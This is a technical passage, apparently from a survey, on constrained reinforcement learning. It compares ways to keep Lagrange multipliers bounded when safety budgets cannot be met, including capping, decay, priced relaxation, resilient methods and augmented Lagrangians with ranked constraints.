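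CUP trains the network to stay close to the policy from the reward step while lowering its cost. To balance the two aims, it minimises

KL divergence from that policy + ν × (estimated cost − budget).

The weight ν is a multiplier that CUP updates by the plain primal-dual rule with step size η, and the pseudocode sets no upper limit on it. If no policy can meet the budget, ν therefore rises by at least ηv per update, as λ does in ordinary primal-dual training. *CSPO* ran CUP with η = 0.01 for 500 rounds. Under the plain rule, a minimum violation of v = 10 would have raised ν by at least 50 over that run. With ν that large, the projection almost entirely reduces cost and does little to keep the policy close to the reward step.

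To justify this approach, Yang, Ji and colleagues state that Slater's condition always holds for the projection problem because their estimate of the cost is zero at the current policy. But by their own definition, the estimate there equals the current policy's cost, and only the terms for the change in policy are zero. The current policy therefore satisfies the projection's constraint only if it is already within budget, so the argument fails when the policy is over budget and the agent needs the projection. The projection may still have a solution if some policy can meet the budget, but the proof doesn't establish this.

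They also plot ν during training and interpret a high value as a sign of a harder task. An impossible budget would also produce a high value, so the tests for a growing λ apply equally to ν.

### Going to the feasible region first

Xuan and colleagues found a related problem in the recovery update of their own method, which calculates target action probabilities and then trains the network to approach them. Moving directly towards the target can leave the policy over budget early on. They therefore add a component along the cost advantages, so that the policy enters the feasible region quickly and then moves along the boundary where reward is unchanged. If the feasible region is empty, the policy never completes the first stage, and the cost component provides no signal for when to start optimising reward.

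### Corrections that grow where the cost is flat: CSPO

CSPO, short for Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization, returns to the geometry of the L² projection. When a policy is over budget, the shortest step to the linearised boundary has length c/|b|. *CSPO* aims for a fraction α of that distance and adds a squared penalty to the objective in place of a direct jump. The penalty raises the effective multiplier from λ to

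λ + αwc, with w = 1/(|b|² + ε),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

The reasoning is that a flat cost surface needs a stronger correction and a steep one needs more caution. A stronger correction is sensible when a flat stretch lies between the policy and the budget, but wrong when the surface is flat because the cost has reached its minimum. The gradient alone does not show which case applies.

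The results for satisfiable budgets support the idea. CSPO's average cost stayed within the limit of 25 on all nine robot tasks. On Ant, it recovered from violations in 3.6 rounds where the gradient was small and 5.3 where it was large, and Humanoid and HalfCheetah showed the same pattern. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stronger correction, because flat and steep regions may differ in other ways. Recovery time, measured from a violation until the agent is safe again, is undefined if the agent never becomes safe.

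CSPO has safeguards that PCPO's formula lacks. It keeps w between fixed bounds, averages it over successive rounds, and stops a round of policy updates early if the KL divergence becomes too large. The upper bound matters most near the lowest cost. In the one-parameter example with a budget of 1, the uncapped correction at θ = 0.01 has a gradient of about 50α. If w cannot exceed 1, the gradient is only 0.02α and falls to zero at the minimum, so the correction can no longer drive the policy away from the lowest cost.

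The ordinary multiplier λ still grows when no policy can meet the budget. The paper assumes that some policy stays strictly below the budget, and its convergence analysis puts an upper limit on λ, but its published algorithm clips λ only at zero. With the listed learning rate of 0.035 and 500 rounds of training, the plain update rule would raise λ by at least 175 if every policy exceeded the budget by at least 10.

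## Capping the multiplier or relaxing the budget

Unlike recovery steps and projections, some methods keep the ordinary policy update and change the rule for λ so that λ stays finite even when no policy can meet the budget. A designer can cap λ, make it decay slightly at every update, or let the agent exceed the budget with a penalty. Each of these replaces the original problem with one that has a solution. That solution may exceed the budget by more than the minimum possible, and may exceed it even when some policy could meet it.

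### A cap on λ

With a cap λ_max, the update becomes

λ ← min(λ_max, max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))).

If every policy exceeds the budget by at least v, λ reaches the cap after at most about (λ_max − λ_0)/(ηv) updates and stays there. From then on the agent maximises J_R − λ_max J_C, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty.

In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, the penalised return at the cap is p(1 − 3λ_max) − λ_max. A cap below 1/3 gives p = 1, with a cost of 5, and a cap above 1/3 gives p = 0, with a cost of 2. There is no intermediate outcome on either side of 1/3 because the trade-off between reward and cost is linear. In the continuous-action problem, the trade-off is a curve, and the cap determines the point on it, a = 1/(6λ_max), provided the cap is at least 1/6.

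When no policy can meet the budget, a high enough cap doesn't change what an ideal agent does, but it helps a learning agent. With λ_max = 5, the agent choosing between the drone's two equally costly routes picks the worse one about 2 per cent of the time, however long training lasts. The cap also limits wind-up. If the designer loosens the budget from 1 to 2.5, λ needs about 190 updates to fall from 5 to 1/3, compared with about 2,000 if it has grown uncapped for 1,000 updates.

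A cap that is too low leaves the agent over budget even when the budget is satisfiable. With a budget of 2.5, the optimal multiplier is 1/3, so a cap of 0.3 leaves the agent at p = 1, over budget by 2.5. If the multiplier stays at its cap, then either no policy meets the budget, the learner cannot find one that does, or the cap is below the optimal multiplier.

The right range is hard to guess because it varies so much between tasks. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* compared its adaptive λ with fixed penalty weights on six simulated robots, with a limit of 25 per cent on average torque. A weight of 0.1 was too low for Swimmer, whose torque was 32.8 per cent. The same weight pushed HalfCheetah's torque down to 13.9 per cent and its reward to −0.4. With the adaptive λ, HalfCheetah earned a reward of 1,547 at a torque of 26.7 per cent, slightly over the limit.

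### Choosing the cap

If some local minimum of the cost is over budget, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* treats the constraint as a regularising term and the multiplier's cap, λ_max, as the most regularisation allowed. The paper gives no rule for choosing λ_max, and its detailed actor-critic pseudocode keeps λ from going below zero but doesn't cap it.

Bohez and colleagues cap λ so that the unconstrained goal's share of the objective, 1/(1 + λ), never drops below a small number ε. The cap is then 1/ε − 1, or 49 for ε = 0.02. They also start λ at the cap. This rule works whether or not the budget is satisfiable, but it does not guarantee that the cap is high enough to enforce a satisfiable budget.

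Theoretical work usually derives the cap from Slater's condition. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, keep each multiplier between 0 and

(2 + 2τ ln A) / ((1 − γ)ζ),

where A is the number of actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and ζ is the margin by which some policy meets the constraint. The number τ is the weight of an entropy bonus, a small reward for choosing actions at random. For γ = 0.99, ζ = 0.1 and a negligible τ, the cap is 2,000. The formula follows from the Slater bound on the optimal multiplier, so the cap is certain to lie above the multiplier that the algorithm is looking for.

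This reasoning does not hold when Slater's condition fails. With a budget of 1 in the risky-action problem, the best possible margin is −1, so the formula gives a negative cap. If the margin were zero, the cap would be infinite. A programmer can still enter a guess such as ζ = 0.5, which gives a cap of 4 in a one-decision problem where γ = 0. But λ then stops at 4 only because the code clips it, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

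### A cap is a price on excess cost

Suppose the agent may exceed the budget by any amount ξ ≥ 0 if it pays κ for each unit. (Here ξ is a permitted excess, not a margin below the budget.) The problem is to

maximise J_R(π) − κξ subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + ξ.

The Lagrangian of the relaxed problem is the original one plus (λ − κ)ξ, where ξ is the amount added to the budget and κ is the penalty per unit of ξ. If λ is greater than κ, this term grows without bound as ξ increases. If λ is at most κ, the term's maximum is zero, reached at ξ = 0. The dual problem is therefore the original dual with λ restricted to [0, κ], so capping λ at κ is equivalent to adding a linear penalty on excess cost.

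*Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks for Weakly Supervised Segmentation* (2015) derived the same upper bound on λ for a network that labels the pixels of an image. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) proves the equivalence for models that must satisfy a constraint at every data point. In its polynomial-fitting example, clipping the multipliers kept the constraints from becoming too restrictive and gave smoother curves that generalised better.

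If some policy can meet the budget, a linear penalty on the excess cost still enforces it when the penalty coefficient κ is greater than the optimal multiplier λ\*. Let π\* be the best policy within the budget, let π be the best policy under the penalty, and let ξ ≥ 0 be the amount by which π exceeds the budget. Because λ\* is an optimal multiplier, J_R(π\*) ≥ J_R(π) − λ\*ξ. Because π is best under the penalty, J_R(π) − κξ ≥ J_R(π\*). Adding the two inequalities gives (κ − λ\*)ξ ≤ 0, so ξ must be zero.

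*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) applies this argument to a controller with a constraint on how each run ends. The method keeps λ between a floor and a cap. The floor prevents a long streak of successes from shrinking λ towards zero, which would remove the pressure to keep succeeding. If the floor is above λ\*, the best policy at every permitted λ meets the constraint. The proof assumes that a finite λ\* exists, so it does not cover unsatisfiable constraints.

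*From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (2026) applies a penalty coefficient of this kind to a planning controller that may be unable to avoid a violation, either just before a crash or because someone set a constraint incorrectly. To find a large enough coefficient, the paper normalises the rest of the controller's objective so that its weights sum to 1. This keeps the multipliers bounded, so a fixed coefficient stays above them in practice.

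When several budgets are incompatible, a linear penalty with equal rates doesn't determine how to divide the excess among them. In the coin-tossing example with budgets of 0.9, the total excess is at least 0.2, and exceeding one budget by 0.2 incurs the same penalty as exceeding each by 0.1. If the rates differ even slightly, the whole excess goes to the budget with the lower rate. *Everywhere Learning* presents this tendency as an advantage because it leaves most constraints untouched, but it may be unwelcome if each budget protects a different person.

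### A multiplier that decays

Another way to keep λ finite is to subtract a small fraction of it at every update:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d − μλ)).

*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) compares this rule to weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly during training. λ stops changing when μλ equals the violation, so it settles at the violation divided by μ. If the violation is steady, each update multiplies λ's distance from that value by 1 − ημ. The step size η must be below 2/μ, or λ overshoots by more each time. With a budget of 1, a violation of 1, μ = 0.5 and η = 0.05, λ settles at 2 and comes within 5 per cent of it in a little more than 100 updates.

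The rule is gradient descent on D(λ) + μλ²/2. For any policy π, D(λ) is at least J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), which is linear in λ. The squared term eventually outweighs any linear term, so the sum always has a minimum, whether or not any policy can meet the budget. With a budget of 1 and μ = 1/2, D(λ) is −λ beyond λ = 1/3, and the sum −λ + λ²/4 is lowest at λ = 2.

Decay shortens wind-up more than the cap of 5 does. If the designer raises the budget to 2.5 after λ has settled at 2, λ falls below 1/3 in about 32 updates.

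The drawback is that decay can make the agent exceed budgets it could meet. λ can settle at a positive value only if the violation is positive, so the agent always exceeds a budget that requires a penalty to enforce. With a budget of 2.5 and μ = 0.5, λ settles near 1/3 and the agent exceeds the budget by about 1/6. It takes the risky action about 22 per cent of the time on average, instead of 17 per cent.

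### Regularised duals and Slater's condition

Lu and colleagues use decay for a different purpose. They want a convergence guarantee for the final policy, not only for an average over training.

The algorithm improves the policy for K steps at the current λ, updates λ with decay, and clips it at the cap. After the last update, it holds λ fixed and trains the policy a little longer. The entropy bonus ensures that each λ has exactly one best policy. In the risky-action problem, this policy is p = 1/(1 + e^(−(1 − 3λ)/τ)), which changes smoothly with λ instead of jumping from 1 to 0 at λ = 1/3.

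The benefit of decay shows in the number of policy-gradient evaluations needed to bring both the loss of return and the violation down to order ε. Ignoring logarithms, the guarantees are:

| Policy steps per update of λ | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to solve each penalised problem accurately | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| One | 1/ε⁷ | 1/ε⁵ |
| One, after training the first policy accurately | 1/ε^5.5 | 1/ε^3.5 |

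Decay helps because it makes the algorithm gradually forget errors in earlier updates, which otherwise accumulate.

All of these convergence theorems assume Slater's condition, which provides the cap on the multiplier and limits the bias from decay. Lu and colleagues prove that the violation at the minimum of the regularised dual is exactly μλ. Under Slater's condition, λ stays below a fixed bound, so the violation shrinks in proportion to μ. They therefore set μ proportional to ε.

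The identity doesn't require Slater's condition, so it also applies when the budget is unsatisfiable. In that case the violation is at least v, so λ is at least v/μ and grows without limit as μ is reduced for greater accuracy. For v = 1 and μ = 0.01, λ is at least 100, unless the cap keeps it lower. A designer who is unsure whether the budget can be met has to choose between a small μ, which enforces satisfiable budgets closely, and a large μ, which keeps λ moderate when the budget is unsatisfiable.

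Lu and colleagues didn't test the second case. They compared their method with five others on a small problem, choosing settings under which the final policy violated the constraint by at most 0.001. Their method converged fastest and didn't oscillate.

### A quadratic price

Decay, like a cap, is equivalent to letting the agent exceed the budget at a price. Let the price of an excess ξ be αξ²:

maximise J_R(π) − αξ² subject to J_C(π) ≤ d + ξ.

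The Lagrangian is

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d) + λξ − αξ².

For a given λ, the best excess is ξ = λ/(2α), and the last two terms then add up to λ²/(4α). The dual function is therefore D(λ) + λ²/(4α). This equals the decaying multiplier's objective, D(λ) + μλ²/2, when

μ = 1/(2α).

A larger penalty coefficient α on the slack ξ makes the multiplier λ decay more slowly. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) points out, for language models trained with a constraint on each example, that the learner doesn't have to track ξ. The paper also notes that the relaxed problem becomes the original one as α goes to infinity. If no policy can meet the original budget, λ then diverges, because λ = 2αξ and ξ cannot fall below v, the smallest violation any policy can achieve.

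With a budget of 1, the risky-action agent maximises p − α(1 + 3p)². The derivative is zero when the excess, 1 + 3p, equals 1/(6α). For α = 1 the formula gives 1/6, but the excess can't be less than 1, so p = 0 and λ = 2α = 2. For α = 0.1 the excess is 1.67, which gives p ≈ 0.22 and λ = 1/3. With this smaller penalty, the agent exceeds the budget by 0.67 more than it must. The agent keeps the excess to the minimum only if α is at least 1/6, and it always takes the risky action if α is 1/24 or less.

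An agent that finds the exact best response keeps switching between the two actions, as it does with a budget of 2.5 under the plain update. With a small step size, only its average behaviour approaches p = 0.22. An entropy bonus would give a single policy but shift p slightly.

The appropriate α depends on the units. If every reward is ten times as large, α = 1 gives the behaviour that α = 0.1 gave before. It also depends on the minimum violation, because the marginal penalty on excess is 2αξ, which is low when ξ is small. With a budget of 1.9, the minimum violation is 0.1, but α = 1 leads to an excess of 0.17.

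A designer can avoid weakening satisfiable budgets by charging κξ + αξ². The same calculation then gives a multiplier that decays only above κ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d − μ max(0, λ − κ))).

A satisfiable budget is left unchanged if κ is above the optimal multiplier, and λ still settles at a finite value when no policy can meet the budget. The next table compares these rules on the risky-action problem, using averages where the agent switches between actions.

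| Rule | Excess, budget 2.5 | λ, budget 2.5 | Excess, budget 1 | λ, budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain update | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | grows forever |
| Cap of 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Cap of 5 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 5 |
| Price ξ² (μ = 0.5) | 0.17 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| Price 0.1ξ² (μ = 5) | 1.67 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1/3 |
| Price 0.5ξ + ξ² | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2.5 |

Quadratic penalties have an advantage when several budgets conflict. In the coin-tossing example, exceeding each of the two budgets by 0.1 incurs a total penalty of 0.02α, while exceeding only one by 0.2 incurs 0.04α, so the agent splits the excess equally.

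### Resilient constrained reinforcement learning

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Ding and colleagues, presents a method that adapts the budgets while it trains the policy, with a penalty for relaxing them. The term "resilient" comes from ecology, where it describes systems that adapt to a disruption by changing how they operate.

Loosening budgets by hand is difficult when there are many. The same problem arises in *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024), which limits a forecasting model's error at each future time step. The effect of loosening one limit is hard to predict because it depends on the model, the data and the learning algorithm.

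#### The equilibrium

Let V(ξ) be the best return when the budget is d + ξ, with V = −∞ if no policy meets even that. Because V is concave, each further unit of relaxation gains at most as much return as the one before. Let h(ξ) be a convex price. A resilient equilibrium is a relaxation at which the marginal gain in return equals the marginal price:

V′(ξ) = h′(ξ).

Up to this point, each further bit of relaxation adds more return than penalty, and beyond it, each adds less. Where V has a kink, V′ can be any slope between the slopes on either side.

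The slope of V is also the Lagrange multiplier of the relaxed problem, so the condition becomes λ = h′(ξ), or λ = 2αξ for a quadratic penalty h(ξ) = αξ². The decaying multiplier settles at this same point. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, V(ξ) = (ξ − 1)/3 for ξ between 1 and 4, so its slope is 1/3. With α = 0.1, the condition holds at ξ = 1.67. With α = 1, the equilibrium is at the kink ξ = 1, where any value of at least 1/3 is a valid slope.

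An equilibrium always exists, and it is unique if h is strictly convex. With several budgets, each gets its own relaxation, which is larger for budgets that reduce return more when enforced.

#### A weaker feasibility assumption

Ding and colleagues replace Slater's condition with the assumption that there is some policy π̄ and some relaxation ξ̄ for which the policy's cost is below d + ξ̄ by a margin ζ > 0. Practically every problem satisfies this assumption, including those with budgets no policy can meet, because ξ̄ can be almost as large as the whole range of possible costs.

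The assumption is enough to bound the multiplier. The optimal λ is at most

(best relaxed value − value of π̄ and ξ̄) / ζ,

where "value" means return minus the price of relaxation. With a budget of 1 and α = 1, the best relaxed value is 0 − 1 = −1. The cautious action with ξ̄ = 1.5 has a margin of 0.5 and a value of −2.25. The bound is 1.25/0.5 = 2.5, compared with a true multiplier of 2. A cap based on this bound is justified even though no policy meets the original budget.

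#### Two algorithms

ResPG-PD, short for resilient policy gradient primal-dual, updates three quantities at once. The policy moves towards actions with a higher penalised value. The relaxation and the multiplier follow

ξ ← ξ + η(λ − h′(ξ)),

λ ← λ + η(J_C(π) − d − ξ),

and the algorithm keeps λ between 0 and twice the bound. Unlike in the decaying rule, ξ doesn't jump to its best value for the current λ but approaches it gradually. After T updates with step size 1/√T, the average shortfall in value and the average violation of the relaxed budgets are both at most proportional to 1/√T. Reaching an accuracy of ε therefore takes about 1/ε² updates, but the guarantee covers averages over training, and the latest policy may still oscillate.

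ResOPG-PD adds an "optimistic" step to prevent this. At each update, it first makes a trial move using the previous gradients, then computes gradients at the trial point and uses them for the real move. Its latest policy, relaxation and multiplier converge, and their squared distance to the solution shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, so the final policy is within ε of optimal after about 1/ε² updates. The proof requires a strongly convex penalty for relaxing the budget, a small enough step size, a positive chance of starting in every state and a unique optimal pattern of state visits.

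#### Three experiments

Ding and colleagues first tested both algorithms on a randomly generated CMDP with 20 states and 5 actions. The constraint required a discounted utility of at least 8, but a linear program showed that no policy could exceed 5.56, so the constraint had to be relaxed by at least 2.44. With a step size of 0.2, ResOPG-PD converged for α = 0.03, 0.2 and 1, while ResPG-PD converged for 0.2 and 1 but oscillated for 0.03. As expected, a higher α led to less relaxation.

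The oscillation may come from the interaction between ξ and λ. If the policy's cost stays constant, the two behave as a damped oscillator, and the curvature of the penalty on ξ provides the damping. For α below 1, the simultaneous updates are stable only if α is greater than η/2. With η = 0.2 that limit is 0.1, which lies between the value of α that failed and the two that worked.

The second experiment adapted Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' task of monitoring two regions and a rewarded central point. Each step in the first region scored 1 and each step in the second scored 1.2. The scores were counted separately, and the required discounted totals were 7 and 9. Meeting both would take 7 + 7.5 = 14.5 units of discounted time, but with γ = 0.9 only 10 are available. Both algorithms relaxed the two requirements by different amounts and avoided the extremes of always returning to the centre and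 never going there. ResPG-PD often oscillated here too. The spring effect can't explain this, because the relaxation penalty was α = 0.1 and the step size only 0.005. The cause was more likely the policy itself.

Solving the equilibrium condition for these settings gives relaxations of 5 and about 4.2, which lower the required totals from 7 to 2 and from 9 to about 4.8. If the agent visited the centre as little as possible, relaxations of about 2.9 and 2.4 would be enough. Most of the extra relaxation lets the agent collect more reward.

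In the third experiment, Ding and colleagues enlarged the task to a 10 × 10 grid with three areas and the same two requirements, at α = 0.08. They compared ResOPG-PD with a version that didn't update the relaxation. The non-resilient version learned a policy that neglected the rewarded area, while ResOPG-PD's policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more reward.

The non-resilient policy behaved as expected under a growing multiplier. When neither required total is within reach, time in the rewarded area takes steps away from the requirements. The experiment therefore shows that relaxing the requirements at a penalty produces a different compromise, which a designer may or may not prefer. All three experiments used small, fully known environments and no neural networks, and Ding and colleagues leave algorithms that learn from samples to future work.

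### Relaxation as a change to the safety requirement

A team that sets a budget of 1 and deploys an agent with a cost of 2.67 is applying a different safety requirement from the one it chose. The algorithm set the new budget automatically, using a formula that includes the agent's reward. Ding and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that more relaxation may raise the return but moves the problem further from the original one.

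One argument for relaxing the budget is that no method could have kept to a budget of 1. The plain multiplier update also ends with an agent over budget, and the growing λ doesn't directly show by how much. Penalizing the relaxation gives a value of ξ in the same units as the cost. The team can publish this value, compare it with what users would tolerate, and reject the agent if it is too high. In the monitoring task, for example, a reviewer would see that a requirement of 7 had become 2.

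That defence is convincing only if the team reports more than ξ. Of the 1.67 excess at α = 0.1, 1 is unavoidable because the budget is unsatisfiable, and the agent accepted the other 0.67 in exchange for reward. To separate the two, the team needs an estimate of the minimum violation, for instance from training on cost alone. It should also check whether the budget was satisfiable, since a purely quadratic penalty relaxes satisfiable budgets too.

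Relaxation can also hide a learning failure. In the two-valley example, an agent stuck in the higher valley exceeds the budget by 0.5, even though some policy can meet it. Under the plain rule, λ keeps growing, which may prompt someone to investigate. With decay, λ settles at 0.5/μ, and it looks as if the budget had to be relaxed by 0.5.

A limit on the relaxation restores the warning. Suppose the team decides that it can accept an excess of at most 0.5 over the budget of 1, and uses the update

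λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d − min(λ/(2α), 0.5))).

The cautious action still exceeds the loosened budget of 1.5 by 0.5, so λ eventually grows by 0.5η at every update. If λ keeps growing under this rule, the agent has not found a policy within the team's stated tolerance.

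## Augmented Lagrangian methods and priorities among constraints

Capping λ, or allowing cost above the budget at a penalty, keeps the multiplier finite by changing the problem. The augmented Lagrangian method keeps the budget and lets λ grow, but adds a squared penalty on the violation, which stabilizes the policy. If the problem is convex and no policy can meet the budget, the agent approaches the highest return available at the smallest possible violation. A 2026 extension lets the designer rank the constraints so the least important ones are violated first.

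### The two updates

Let c be the violation, J_C(π) − d. The first update chooses the policy that maximises

J_R(π) − [max(0, λ + ηc)² − λ²] / (2η),

and the second moves the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + ηc).

The penalty parameter η sets both the strength of the squared penalty and the step size for λ. When λ + ηc is positive, the penalty equals λc + ½ηc², the usual multiplier term plus a squared one. *CSPO* points out that this penalty applies even to a policy slightly under budget. Once the policy is under budget by more than λ/η, the penalty is constant and only the reward matters. With several budgets, each has its own multiplier and penalty.

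The update rule for λ is the same as in plain primal-dual training, but the policy responds to the new value of λ instead of the old one. This is because the gradient of the penalty is the cost gradient b multiplied by max(0, λ + ηc), which is the value of λ after the update.

The next table shows the difference this makes in the risky-action problem, with η = 0.05 and λ starting at 0.

| Update | p, budget 2.5 | λ afterwards | p, budget 1 | λ afterwards |
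|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.383 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.433 |
| 1,000 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0 | 50.2 |

With a budget of 2.5, the plain agent switches between the two actions forever. The augmented agent reaches the optimal probability of 1/6 at the fourth update and stays there. With a budget of 1, the augmented agent's policy also settles, but λ climbs by 0.05 per update, as it does under the plain rule.

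Hestenes and Powell independently introduced the method in 1969 to improve on pure penalty methods. A pure quadratic penalty generally meets a constraint only as its weight η goes to infinity, and a very large weight makes each optimisation problem hard to solve accurately. Adding a multiplier allows η to stay constant.

### Convergence to the closest feasible problem

Chiche and Gilbert (2016) studied the method on infeasible convex quadratic programs with linear constraints. They proved that the solutions converge to those of the closest feasible problem and gave rules for adjusting η to reach any desired linear rate of convergence. Dai and Zhang (2023) proved a result for more general convex problems, but it required differentiable functions and a well-behaved trade-off between the objective and the constraints. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for infeasible convex optimization problems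 and diverging proximal-point algorithms* (Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor, 2025) reviews both results and removes most of these requirements.

Their theorem is that the vector of constraint violations converges to c̄, the shortest vector that is achievable or a limit of achievable ones, even though the multipliers diverge. Each vector has one entry per constraint, which is zero if the solution meets that constraint. For a single unsatisfiable budget, c̄ is the minimum violation v. If the problem is feasible, c̄ is zero and the same algorithm solves the original problem, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance which case applies.

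The speed of convergence depends on the sum of the penalty parameters used so far, S_k = η_0 + … + η_{k−1}. If the closest feasible problem has a finite value, the distance from the current violations to c̄ shrinks at least as fast as 1/√S_k, and the squared length of the violation vector approaches its minimum at least as fast as 1/S_k. For a single unsatisfiable budget, the second rate gives a tighter bound on the excess violation c − v. Since c² − v² is at least 2v(c − v), the excess shrinks at least as fast as 1/S_k, or 1/k when η is constant.

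The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The objective and the constraints are convex (for a return to be maximised, concave).
- The penalty parameters add up to infinity.
- The errors in solving the successive problems shrink quickly. With constant η, the k-th solution has to come within roughly 1/k⁴ of the best achievable value.

The solutions themselves approach those of the closest feasible problem if that problem has a finite value and the objective and constraints share no recession direction. A recession direction is one in which a solution could move forever without making things worse.

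A guaranteed convergence rate for the objective also requires a finite optimal multiplier for the closest feasible problem. The continuous-action problem with a budget of 1 doesn't have one, because raising the budget slightly above the lowest cost, from 2 to 2 + ξ, increases the best return from 0 to √(ξ/3), and this curve is infinitely steep at ξ = 0. Andrews, Carpentier and Taylor use almost the same problem to show where Dai and Zhang's assumptions fail. Their own theorem still guarantees that the action converges to 0, but gives no rate for the reward. A finite multiplier always exists when the constraints are linear and the objective is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded.

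"Closest" depends on how the designer writes the problem. In the coin-tossing example with budgets of 0.9, the two violations always add up to 0.2, so the shortest violation vector is (0.1, 0.1). If the designer measures the second cost and its budget in units ten times smaller, its violation counts 100 times as much in the squared length. The method then exceeds the first budget by 0.198 and the second by only 0.002, in the original units. The choice of units therefore sets priorities between the budgets, even if the designer didn't intend it to.

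### Why the policy settles while λ diverges

For a convex problem, the highest value of the augmented Lagrangian over all policies equals the minimum over μ ≥ 0 of

D(μ) + (μ − λ)² / (2η),

and the μ that achieves this minimum is the new multiplier. Optimisers call this a proximal step. It lowers the dual function D but charges for distance from the current λ.

As with the decaying multiplier, the squared term guarantees a minimum even when D has none. In the risky-action problem with a budget of 1, D(μ) = −μ for μ > 1/3, and each step in that region increases λ by η. A proximal step uses the slope of D at the new λ rather than the old one, so it stops at a kink that an ordinary gradient step could jump across.

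The slopes of D correspond to the violations that policies can achieve. Because D is convex, its slope never gets steeper as λ moves downhill, and it approaches the gentlest slope available, whose size is the minimum violation. So λ goes to infinity while its increments, divided by η, converge to c̄. Linear programming solvers use similar increments to detect infeasibility.

The proximal step also stops the agent from flipping between incompatible budgets. In the two-budget example, where one budget requires p ≤ 0.3 and the other 1 − p ≤ 0.3, a plain primal-dual agent alternates between p = 0 and p = 1. If action A has a reward of 1, η = 5, and both multipliers start at 0, the augmented agent first chooses p = 0.6, then p = 0.5 at every later update, and both multipliers rise by 1 at each of those later updates. The latest policy is already the compromise, so there is no need to store and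 average old policies.

### Ranking the constraints

Splitting the violation evenly is rarely what a designer wants when one constraint protects lives and the other protects comfort. Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya put the constraints into two groups, A and B, with separate penalty parameters η_A and η_B. Group B is the important one. If both parameters stay fixed, the violations converge to the achievable pair that minimises

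η_A |c_A|² + η_B |c_B|²,

which amounts to a change of units, as in the coin-tossing example. In the hierarchical method, the ratio η_A/η_B goes to zero during training, so a violation of B becomes ever more expensive relative to one of A.

The theorem assumes that the problem is convex, that the constraints have no recession direction, and that some solution satisfies group B. Under these assumptions, the method converges to the solution of three nested problems: satisfy B exactly, then violate A as little as possible, then optimize the objective among the solutions that remain. When A and B are compatible, this is equivalent to the original problem.

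The first part of the proof is a short comparison. Let c_A* be the smallest violation of A among solutions that satisfy B. The pair (c_A*, 0) is achievable, so the minimising pair can't score worse:

η_A |c_A|² + η_B |c_B|² ≤ η_A |c_A*|².

Dividing by η_B shows that |c_B|² is at most (η_A/η_B)|c_A*|², which goes to zero. Dividing by η_A shows that |c_A| is at most |c_A*|. The second part has to show that the algorithm tracks a target that moves whenever the ratio changes. The paper states that the earlier proof carries over with a matrix in place of η, but doesn't analyze the effect of a changing ratio.

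The coin-tossing example behaves as the theorem predicts. With η_A = 5/(i + 1) and η_B = 15, where i counts updates from 0, the agent exceeds budget A by 0.15 and budget B by 0.05 at the first update. At the fifteenth, it exceeds them by 0.196 and 0.004, and it meets budget B exactly only in the limit.

Under a ranking, the agent gives up any amount of reward, and accepts any violation of A, for the smallest improvement in B. Suppose a shortcut gains one unit of reward but adds 0.001 to a cost whose budget cannot be met. The agent would never take the shortcut under a ranking, but under priced relaxation it would do so at any marginal price below 1,000. A ranking suits constraints that the designer would put before everything else, and the designer does not have to guess a price.

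### The toy-car experiment

Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya tested the method on the simulated car with conflicting acceleration and braking constraints. The car drives around a stadium-shaped track where a pedestrian may suddenly appear on a crosswalk. Constraint A limits the total acceleration from braking and cornering to 2.5. Constraint B requires a deceleration of at least v²/(2D) whenever a pedestrian is visible. Here v is the car's speed and D is the free distance. At a speed of 1.9, the highest starting speed, the car can meet both constraints only if D is at least 0.72.

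The expert demonstrations come from a noisy automatic controller that brakes at a random level between 2 and 3. Some demonstrations therefore exceed the acceleration limit, and others end in a collision. A neural network learned to copy 1,000 of these demonstrations over 15 rounds, each with 5,000 training steps and one multiplier update. Every trained policy then drove 2,000 test runs.

| Policy | η for acceleration | η for braking | Collision rate |
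|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | – | – | 18% |
| Acceleration limit only | 5/(i + 1) | – | 31% |
| Equal priority | 15 | 15 | 14% |
| Hierarchical | 5/(i + 1) | 15 | 0% |

The hierarchical policy exceeded the acceleration limit when it had to and hit no pedestrians in 2,000 runs. Zero collisions would be unlikely if that network's true collision rate were above about 0.15 per cent.

This is a good demonstration that the ranking works as intended, but the task is small, and the result doesn't show how much the changing ratio contributes. The paper has no run with only the braking constraint, which might also have avoided every collision, and no run with fixed unequal penalties. By the fifteenth round the ratio was 1 to 45. In the coin-tossing example, fixed penalties in that ratio give the same violations as the fifteenth hierarchical update.

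The task is also imitation learning, which makes the constraints easier to handle than in reinforcement learning. Both constraints apply to the network's output at recorded data points, so the program can calculate the violations exactly. In reinforcement learning, changing the policy changes which states the agent visits, and the agent has to estimate the new policy's costs from new episodes.

### When the top priority is unsatisfiable

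The hierarchical theorem assumes that group B can be satisfied. This is reasonable in the toy task, because constraint B applies only to the deceleration value that the network outputs, and the network can output a higher one. A real car's brakes are limited. The car in the earlier braking example, travelling at 20 metres per second and 30 metres from an obstacle, would need to decelerate at 6.7 metres per second squared to stop in time, but can manage only 5.

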